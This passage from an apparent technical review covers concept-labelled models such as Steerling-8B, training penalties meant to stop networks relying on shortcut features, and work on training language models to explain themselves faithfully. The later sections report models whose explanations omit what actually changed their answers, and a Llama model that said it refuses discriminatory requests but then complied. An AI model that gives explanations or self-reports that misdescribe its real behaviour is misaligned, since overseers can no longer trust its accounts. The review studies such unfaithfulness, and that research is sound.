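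| Match between embeddings and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is less impressive than it looks because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk in its own test. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, reports a more informative figure. Given one example with a concept and one without it, the model ranks the one with the concept higher 96.2% of the time.

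The favoured tokens match the names, but imperfectly, since a score of 3 means that they partly fit the name and a score of 4 means that they mostly fit it. None of the four measures tests whether a labelled variable also carries information that its card leaves out.

*Concept contribution* is the measure closest to coverage. It compares the sizes of the three terms, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

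The numerator behind the value of 0.876 includes the unlabelled variables, so the value is not the share of a prediction that named concepts explain. In the "goal" example, the measure gives (1.2 + 2.9)/4.7 = 0.87, while the labelled share is 1.2/4.7 = 0.26. The example's numbers are invented, and the real labelled share could be higher or lower. Madsen and colleagues don't report it separately.

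One of their experiments suggests that concept contribution depends a good deal on the unlabelled variables. In the smaller model, they compressed only the embeddings of these variables, to save memory. Concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, although the labels had not changed.

Ignoring signs can also make the measure understate the residual's contribution. Suppose the labelled term is 5, the unlabelled term −4.5 and the residual 0.5. The score is 1, and half of it comes from the residual. But the measure is 9.5/10 = 0.95, because it counts the two large terms in full even though they mostly cancel.

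A more direct test is to remove a part and see what the model can still do. Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the ratio is that the model's performance on those benchmarks depends mostly on the other two parts. Removing the unlabelled variables as well would test the labels in the same way, by showing how well the model performs with named concepts alone.

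### Do the labelled directions steer the text?

If an embedding represents its concept, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this method, called steering, with 72 concepts near the end of pretraining. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. Steering also worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength.

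The researchers think this happens because training never included such edits. This kind of steering adds the embedding in earlier layers, so later layers process the change before it reaches the concept module. The exact sum describes only edits inside the module and doesn't predict what those later layers will do.

They therefore trained the model to respond to steering. During four short phases of mid-training, they added a concept's embedding at the tokens that expressed the concept. One new loss rewarded the matching concept activation, and another rewarded words with a high lift for that concept. Afterwards, steering scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, and its combined score was about the same as prompting the earlier model. Because the second loss directly rewards a concept for favouring its characteristic words, it may itself improve the match between embeddings and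 names, but that match had already reached 3.73 before this training.

As part of a wider comparison of methods, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced the concept activations predicted by Steerling-8B's module with chosen values. It concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly. The paper describes all 33,732 labels as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues place only 8% of them under medicine. The model therefore has far fewer concepts relevant to medical errors than the paper's description implies.

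### A guarantee for particular questions

Madsen and colleagues would reply that they never promised a full account of the model. They call their guarantee "targeted", meaning that it covers specified questions. A user can ask which parts of the input affected an output, which concepts contributed to it, and which training passages resemble it. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

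This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects an explanation of every neuron, but it is less convincing about coverage. The paper defines a concept as a variable paired with a written card, and the 101,196 unlabelled variables had no cards during training. Counting only the variables that had cards would give the labelled share, which the paper doesn't report.

Concepts can also be named after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each unlabelled concept from the pattern in the tokens its embedding favours. The patterns include British spellings, typing errors and words for "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's own representations, the unlabelled concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones, though the two groups overlapped considerably. A language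 model rated both groups about equally clear.

These later names are post hoc explanations and, like other such explanations, they may not fit. The compression adds to that uncertainty because it confines all 101,196 embeddings to a space with only 256 independent directions. Many different combinations of unlabelled variables can therefore make exactly the same contribution to the hidden state. The model activates one of these combinations, but the others would produce the same token scores and text.

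For the word "goal", a user who asks how much "sports" contributed gets an exact answer of 0.5. Ruling out the influence of gender is harder. The labelled concepts include demographic references, which the user can check first, but the other 3.5 points of the score come from variables that were named only afterwards, if at all, and from an unnamed residual.

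## What changes when a network is penalised for relying on the wrong features?

A person who can't rule out that a finished network uses gender might instead train a network not to use it. The explanation is then a list of features that should not matter, and training penalises the network for relying on them. This usually weakens the influence of the marked features, but it doesn't determine which unmarked features the network uses instead.

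### A penalty on the gradient

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2017, the one that stopped a network from reading digits off grey patches. The sensitivity that it penalises at the marked inputs is called the *gradient*. Let $x_{nd}$ be one input of example *n*, such as one pixel of one image, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class *k*. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. The loss is

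$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. There is also a small standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients at the relevant pixels, because a network that is confident about an image often has small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients there should be.

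Developers normally choose a number like λ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading patches, the network that uses the patches scores best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are about the same size.

In another of their experiments, two rules fitted the training data equally well. Each image had 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners always matched and the three middle pixels of the top row always differed; in the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training step included some of them.

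### Three inputs that always agree

Those images contained only two usable rules, so ruling out one left the other, but real data usually contain more. Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using three inputs: the bird's shape, the background, and a bluish tint that water reflects onto the feathers. Each input is +1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and the three always agree in the training photographs. The network's score is a weighted sum of the three, and a positive score means waterbird.

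A person marks the background as irrelevant but doesn't think of the tint. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can penalise the gradient of the score itself. For a weighted sum, the gradient at each input is that input's weight, so the penalty is the square of the background's weight.

| Weights (shape, background, tint) | Score in training, waterbird on water | Penalty | Score for an untinted waterbird on land |
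|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three networks predict equally well in training. The penalty rules out the network that uses the background, but it is zero for the other two, and only one of those recognises a waterbird on land. The network that uses the tint conforms perfectly to the explanation, but its prediction for that bird is just as uncertain as the background network's.

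Ordinary training can even favour the wrong weights. The standard penalty on large weights is the sum of their squares, which is 4 for (2, 0, 0) but only 2 for (1, 0, 1), so it favours (1, 0, 1). Training without that penalty does the same if the weights for shape and tint start out equal. The two inputs always agree, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and they stay equal.

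Ross and colleagues have a partial remedy for incomplete marks. They train a network, mark the input features where its gradients are largest, train another that is penalised for relying on them, and repeat. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that work in different ways. On the digits with grey patches, one repetition was enough to find a network that ignored the patches, without anyone marking them. The expert still has to recognise which networks rely on a shortcut.

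A gradient also describes only what happens very close to the given input. Suppose the background's contribution to the score is flat around −1 and around +1 but jumps from one level to another halfway between. The gradient is zero for every training photograph, although swapping the background changes the score by the full height of the jump. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient that can be found nearby:

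$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

Here *m* is the mask, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is a small change to the marked inputs. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for real networks, so the method approximates it. It still doesn't penalise a jump farther away than ε.

### Penalising combinations of features

Some shortcuts don't sit in particular pixels. If every handwritten 3 is red, the colour is in the same pixels as the shape. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, dealt with this by penalising groups of inputs. They used *contextual decomposition*, a method that splits a network's score, layer by layer, into a part β that comes from a chosen group *S* of inputs and a part γ that contains everything else. Apart from a rescaling step, their loss is

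$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \big| \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \big|$$

where $t_{i,S}$ is the contribution that a person wants the group to make in example *i*. A target of zero means that the group should be ignored.

Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned to rely almost exclusively on colour. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. The improvement was only partial, since a network that had switched fully to shape would have got nearly every digit right.

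The researchers also tested the penalty on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colourful patch beside them, but none of the cancers did. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched photographs out of training gave 0.59, so most of the gain was available without any explanation. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, though memory limits kept the researchers from tuning it as thoroughly.

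Training towards a target explanation can also increase a network's reliance on a feature. In data on whether defendants reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly classed as high-risk 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%. When Rieger and colleagues trained the network to give race and its interactions more importance, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. They think the network needed race to learn that other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups.

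### Making a network easier to explain

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalised something else. Their method doesn't need anyone to say which features are right. It rewards the network for behaving, in the neighbourhood of each example, like a simple weighted sum. For an example *x*, the program picks *m* nearby points $x'_j$, finds the weighted sum β that best matches the network's outputs there, and penalises the remaining error:

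$$R(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - \beta \cdot x'_j\big)^2$$

Post hoc explanations of the resulting networks were at least 25% more accurate on most measures, and often more than 50%, while the networks' predictions were similar in accuracy or slightly better. The researchers then asked people to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by explanations. The 54 participants included in the analysis needed an average of 8.00 changes with the new network and 11.45 with an ordinary one.

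This penalty improves the quality of the explanation but doesn't constrain its content, so a network that relies entirely on the background can still be very easy to explain. The penalty is zero for all three networks in the bird example because they are already weighted sums.

### From a sentence to a training signal

These losses don't take sentences as input, so someone has to translate an instruction such as "ignore the coloured patches" into numbers, and the translation can go wrong. Rieger and colleagues wrote a program that divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose colour differed strongly from typical white skin. This avoids marking thousands of images by hand, but the rule could also mark unusual skin. For film reviews, they first added the words "he" and "she" to the training data so that one appeared in positive reviews and the other in negative ones. They then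 translated "gender should not matter" into a target of zero for both words, and accuracy on test reviews that contained them rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) uses a vision-language model to turn a phrase describing the task into a map of the matching parts of each image. The classifier is then trained to match its attention to this map. This method doesn't require anyone to know which shortcuts the data contain, but any mistakes in the map also become part of what the classifier is trained to match.

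A network can also learn to produce explanations as an extra output. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained software agents in simulated rooms with four objects each. An agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, for example the only green object. During training, a program wrote short sentences about the objects' properties and why a choice was right or wrong. A small network attached to the agent's memory was trained to predict these sentences, and training on its errors also adjusted the memory and the visual layers. The reward didn't depend on the sentences, and the agents didn't need them after training.

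Agents that predicted explanations solved over 90% of the tasks. In the three-dimensional rooms, agents without explanations did little better than chance.

In another version, similar to the bird example, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. With the same rewards, agents whose explanations mentioned only one of the three features chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

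A likely reason is that the memory had to represent shape to predict sentences about it, so the part of the agent that chooses could read shape from the same memory. Unlike a penalty, which forbids the marked feature without favouring any replacement, predicting explanations makes the explained feature easier to use without forbidding the others.

The content of the explanations mattered, since irrelevant ones taken at random from other situations did not help. Giving the agents the explanations as inputs didn't help either, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a prediction it has to make. These results come from a few training runs in artificial rooms, and the researchers mention a study of language tasks that found no benefit from using explanations as targets. The results also concern only what the agents chose. Whether the predicted sentences accurately describe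 how an agent chose is a separate problem for models that explain themselves.

### When irrelevant highlights help just as much

Random explanations failed for these agents but worked surprisingly well in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures. These networks often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a network can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this because the common answers differ between its training and test questions. Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, trained networks to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant, and improved test accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

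Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. They created the irrelevant highlights by inverting the human scores, so that the least important regions became the most important. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The network scored 40.1% without highlights.

| Highlights used in training | HINT | SCR |
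|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions, from people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences within each column are too small to be statistically significant. The networks also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, whichever highlights they had received.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss helped by interfering with training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70 and 76%, so the networks had partly unlearned the common answers. This helps only when the common answers change between training and testing. On a similar dataset where they stay the same, the two methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, even with human highlights.

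They then tested this account with a loss that uses no highlights. For a fixed 1% of the training questions, the loss pushes the scores of all possible answers, including the right one, towards zero. The network trained with this crude penalty reached 48.9%.

The human highlights did have some effect on which regions the networks relied on. The region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions more often with human highlights than with the other highlights, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. A rise in accuracy after training on explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations caused it, unless random explanations fail to produce the same rise.

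### Replies to the negative result

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined four extra training objectives. The network should answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, be unsure when it sees only irrelevant ones, give irrelevant regions no importance, and have importance scores that match the human ones. The combination improved accuracy on several datasets, by up to 4.7 points on test questions with a different mix of answers from the training questions. They also tested random highlights in place of the human ones, and these did not produce the improvement.

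Answers were more accurate when the explanation was both plausible and faithful, but not when it was plausible and unfaithful. Matching human highlights therefore seems to help only if the explanation reflects what the network uses. However, measures of whether a network is "right for the right reasons" predicted its accuracy on changed data no better than its ordinary accuracy did.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame the data. These networks receive only a list of objects that another program has detected in the picture. If that program misses a cow, no highlight can teach the network to use it. In their main dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Highlights chosen by position alone also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 were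 relevant.

They added the missing objects to the training data, highlighted only the relevant ones, and tested on questions whose objects the program had detected correctly. The table shows each method's gain, in percentage points, over a network trained on the same inputs without highlights, measured on test questions with a different mix of answers.

| Method | Usual data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
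| VisFIS | +0.9 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign, which matches the network's attention to the highlights | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.6 |

The reply partly succeeds, because good highlights can clearly help when the picture contains what they point to. But the corrected test covers only about a quarter of the questions, and the correction needs a complete description of every training picture, which developers rarely have. The two methods that Shrestha and colleagues criticised also gained the least.

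In recent studies of image classification, the quality of the highlights affected the results. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, found that poor highlights can make a classifier perform worse than using no highlights. They train a second network to produce the highlights. This removes the human work, but the classifier no longer conforms to anything a person specified. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), better guide maps raised accuracy on an unfamiliar collection of photographs from 46.6% to 56.8%.

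### Where the method stands in 2026

Even perfect highlights may change a network's explanation more than its behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. Because they had built the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment.

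Dembinsky and colleagues compared two uses of that knowledge. One penalises the network's importance scores, either for falling outside the garment, as in the 2017 method, or for not matching its outline. This moved up to 14 percentage points more of the total importance onto the garment, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the label. The other adds training images in which everything except the garment is hidden. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in how well the importance scores matched the garment. Both accuracy gains are somewhat higher than a developer who doesn't know the shortcut should expect, because the researchers chose each λ by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, which such a developer would not have.

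Hiding the surroundings worked best against squares and backgrounds. It worked less well against the colour cast, which also covers the garment. Masking the water in the bird example likewise leaves the tint on the feathers.

In one case, with a strong corner-square shortcut and all four VisFIS objectives, the network became more accurate without the shortcut, relied more on the garment, and had importance scores that pointed to the garment. But those scores became worse at predicting which changes to the image would alter the output. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had changed the explanation more than the behaviour. They relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Detecting the problem required changing the image, because the importance scores alone suggested that training had succeeded.

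Another response is to move the penalty inside the network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked with 2,066 training pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. To find out how the network represents the background, they showed it 64 other birds on both backgrounds and took the average difference between the activations. This gives a direction *v*, and the loss penalises the score's sensitivity to movement along it:

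$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)^2\big]$$

Here *z* is the activation and *s* is the score computed from it. Fel and colleagues also tried several related penalties. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handled worst. Ordinary training reached 51.6%, and training with the penalties reached 93 to 97.7%, about as high as training on balanced pictures.

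The three-input example shows how the pairs help. If the same bird really moves from water to land, its background and tint change together. The direction is then (0, 1, 1)/√2, and the penalty is half the square of the sum of the background and tint weights. This gives 0.5 for (1, 1, 0), 0 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 0, 1), so only the network that relies on the bird's shape alone has no penalty. The 64 pairs supply information that the training pictures lack. But if someone makes the pairs by pasting a cut-out bird onto a new background, the tint on the feathers stays the same, so the direction doesn't include tint and (1, 0, 1) again has a penalty of zero.

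During training, the network can also change how it represents the background. When Fel and colleagues kept *v* fixed, the score became insensitive to that direction, but the layers below began to encode the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore recalculated *v* from the same pairs every 50 training steps. The penalty then kept up with these changes, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%.

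## Does training a model to explain itself make its explanations true?

Training can make a language model's explanations fit its behaviour much better, as long as the training targets come from the model's own behaviour rather than from human-written explanations. But a better fit doesn't prove that the explanations improved, because training may have changed the behaviour instead.

### Changing the words or changing the behaviour

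In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It replied that it doesn't respond to them, but it complied when a user then requested an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. Developers could train the model to describe its behaviour more accurately, or they could train it to refuse such requests, as it said it does.

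Suppose *y* is the model's response to a request *x*, and *e* is its explanation in answer to a general question *q* about such requests. A score φ(*e*, *y*) is high when the explanation correctly predicts the response. The two kinds of training then have these losses:

$$L_{\text{explanation}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(e,y)\,\log p(e \mid q)\big], \qquad L_{\text{behaviour}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(e,y)\,\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

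The two training methods use the same score, but the first makes high-scoring explanations more probable and the second makes high-scoring responses more probable. Because the same weights produce both explanations and responses, training on explanations can accidentally change the model's behaviour. Researchers have to measure both the explanations and the behaviour to find out which changed.

Training a model to imitate human-written explanations does not make its explanations true, because the loss rewards only resemblance to what people wrote. If a model diagnoses heart disease from a patient's age, but the doctor who wrote the training explanation relied on chest pain, the loss rewards the model for citing chest pain.

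### Testing an explanation by changing the input

We usually can't observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers change one factor in the input and see whether the answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and has to choose whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses "to be helpful". The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model switches to "to take credit". Nothing else in the input changed, so the word must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation would not have given the word as a reason.

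Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained T5 models, an older family of language models, on human-written explanations, then tried up to 32 insertions in each input. For 31 to 59% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset, at least one insertion changed the answer but was missing from the explanation. Because the search needed only one failure per input, these figures are not the share of all explanations that were unfaithful. They do show that, for many inputs, a model trained to imitate human explanations can still omit something that changed its answer. Wiegreffe (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language*, also found that teaching T5 models to produce explanations somewhat reduced their accuracy.

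Counting only the omissions would favour a model that mentions every word. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the insertion changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, the correlation is

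$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.6$$

A model that mentions every insertion gets zero, as does one that never mentions any.

Atanasova and colleagues point out a limitation of the test. An inserted word may affect the output indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Tests of this kind compare a model's outputs with each other, so they may measure only whether the outputs are consistent, not whether the explanation describes the process that produced them.

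### How much explanations help before any special training

The first section described a broader test, in which an observer uses explanations to predict a model's answers to related questions. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit with the *normalised simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an observer predicts 80% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. A negative gain means the explanations mislead the observer. The related questions came from real datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and income, and differed from the original in at most two features. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives the gains of 11 to 37% reported earlier.

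Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The average gain for each family of models fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, so most of it doesn't depend on that information.

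The measure is also an average, with results ranging from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. It depends on which related questions the researchers choose. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone, so the results may not carry over to models that do. An explanation can also predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose a model relies on blood pressure but its explanation cites age. If the older patients in the test questions usually have higher blood pressure, the explanation will still help predict the model's answers.

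### Explaining a model that stays fixed

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues left the model they wanted to explain unchanged, so its behaviour could not shift during training. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice exam questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered with and without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

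In a second task, the researchers trained the copy to predict how changing the model's activations would affect the next word. For example, they ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The table shows the percentage of explanations that were exactly right.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
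|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1 | 54.1 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. The trained copy also did better than the trained Llama model, which suggests that it used information about its own workings. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe individual activations in words, which the next section covers.

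In this study, the recorded answers were fixed, so only the explanations could change. But the copy that gives the explanations is no longer the model that gave the answers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. If training has changed how the copy responds to hints, its explanations could describe the original model accurately but not the copy.

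### Explaining a model that changes during training

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested the trained models on their own new answers. They used Tulu-2, an open model, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Since nobody has a supply of explanations known to be true, they constructed approximate ones. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

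$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

For "I hate waking up early", the probability of "negative" might fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without "hate", which gives that word an influence of 0.5. If the probability falls by much less without any other word, the constructed explanation is "hate". Doi and colleagues trained each model on about 50,000 such explanations in one of three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer should change. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instruction examples to keep the models from losing other skills.

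An explanation passed the test if making the change it pointed to altered the trained model's answer. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed when the model judged whether tweets were positive or negative.

| Model and style | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, naming | 12.0 | 12.6 | 30.0 |
| 7B, blanking out | 10.2 | 9.9 | 27.1 |
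| 7B, replacing | 17.3 | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| 13B, naming | 14.0 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| 13B, blanking out | 11.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| 13B, replacing | 30.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 |

A pass rate of 30% is better than it looks, because often no single word decides the answer. Even the constructed explanations that named words passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Training on correct answers hardly helped, so the gains came from training on the explanations. Training on one style of explanation also improved the others. Results on two further tasks were less consistent, and the smaller model's pass rate for naming words in news headlines fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

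Training also changed the models' behaviour, although the loss covered only the explanations. Doi and colleagues' own figures show that, after training to name words, accuracy at sorting news headlines by topic fell from 75.0 to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5 to 59.7% for the larger, though they report no significant drop in accuracy. A model whose answers have become less stable could pass the test more often without explaining itself any better. Comparing how often the answer changes when a random word is blanked out, before and after training, would help to separate less stable answers from better explanations.

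### Can there be a fixed answer key?

Cheah and colleagues argue that faithful explanations cannot have a fixed answer key. Whether an explanation should mention an inserted word such as "secretly" depends on whether the word changed that model's answer, and its effect may change as the model trains. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several explanations and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The insertions were either single words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that influenced the answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

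Training raised Phi-CCT from starting values mostly near zero. For single words, it reached 0.536 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 in Qwen3-8B, and for opinions it reached 0.664 and 0.607. On datasets the models hadn't trained on, it reached up to 0.691. Training on single words carried over only weakly to opinions in Llama (0.178) and didn't carry over in Qwen.

For comparison, Cheah and colleagues trained the same models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to detect the influence but still didn't mention it in their explanations. The paper gives the same two scores for detecting opinions as for disclosing them, so one pair may be a copying error.

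The explanations became shorter and more selective, and didn't simply copy more of the input. But the scoring program looks only for forms of the inserted word, so it would miss a paraphrase, and it could credit an explanation that mentions an inserted word such as "secretly" only to deny that it mattered.

It is unclear how much training changed the model's behaviour. Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label each insertion as influential or not, and kept those labels throughout training. They warn that some of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. They also describe their evaluation inconsistently, once as using the trained model's answers and once as using the original model's. If it used the original model's answers, the scores measure how well the trained model's explanations describe the original model.

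Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens when the answer key becomes outdated. They recorded how Qwen3-8B responded to hints and trained it on explanations of those responses. To keep its behaviour close to the original, they added a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

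The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The model's behaviour still changed a little during training. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the training label would be that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model might answer B either way. The label would then be wrong, because removing the hint would no longer change the answer.

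Surprisingly, the trained model usually gave the new, true explanation. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's own stories, and 63% for refusals that might depend on a user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In the hint task, 86% of the model's behaviour stayed the same with the penalty, compared with 54% without it.

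Guo and colleagues checked whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained one, and the copy was right 78.5% of the time. The trained model was right about itself about 88% of the time, so it had an advantage that the copy lacked. They suspect that the trained model learned to reuse the computation behind its answers when it explains them. In support of this, replacing activations tended to shift its answer and explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

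So the right answers depend on the model, as Cheah and colleagues argue, but the training labels need not be updated every time the model changes. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the share of labels that agreed with the model's current behaviour and randomised the rest. The explanations followed the model when at least 70% of the labels agreed with it, but the effect collapsed at 60%. Yet the effect survived when all the labels described a Llama model whose correct explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although accuracy fell to 69%. These two results are hard to reconcile, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain when the effect appears.

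The effect also extended to behaviour that the model learned separately. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions with hints, without giving it any explanations for them, and it then explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time. However, they trained a separate model for each task, and every explanation followed the same template.

### When the explanation comes before the answer

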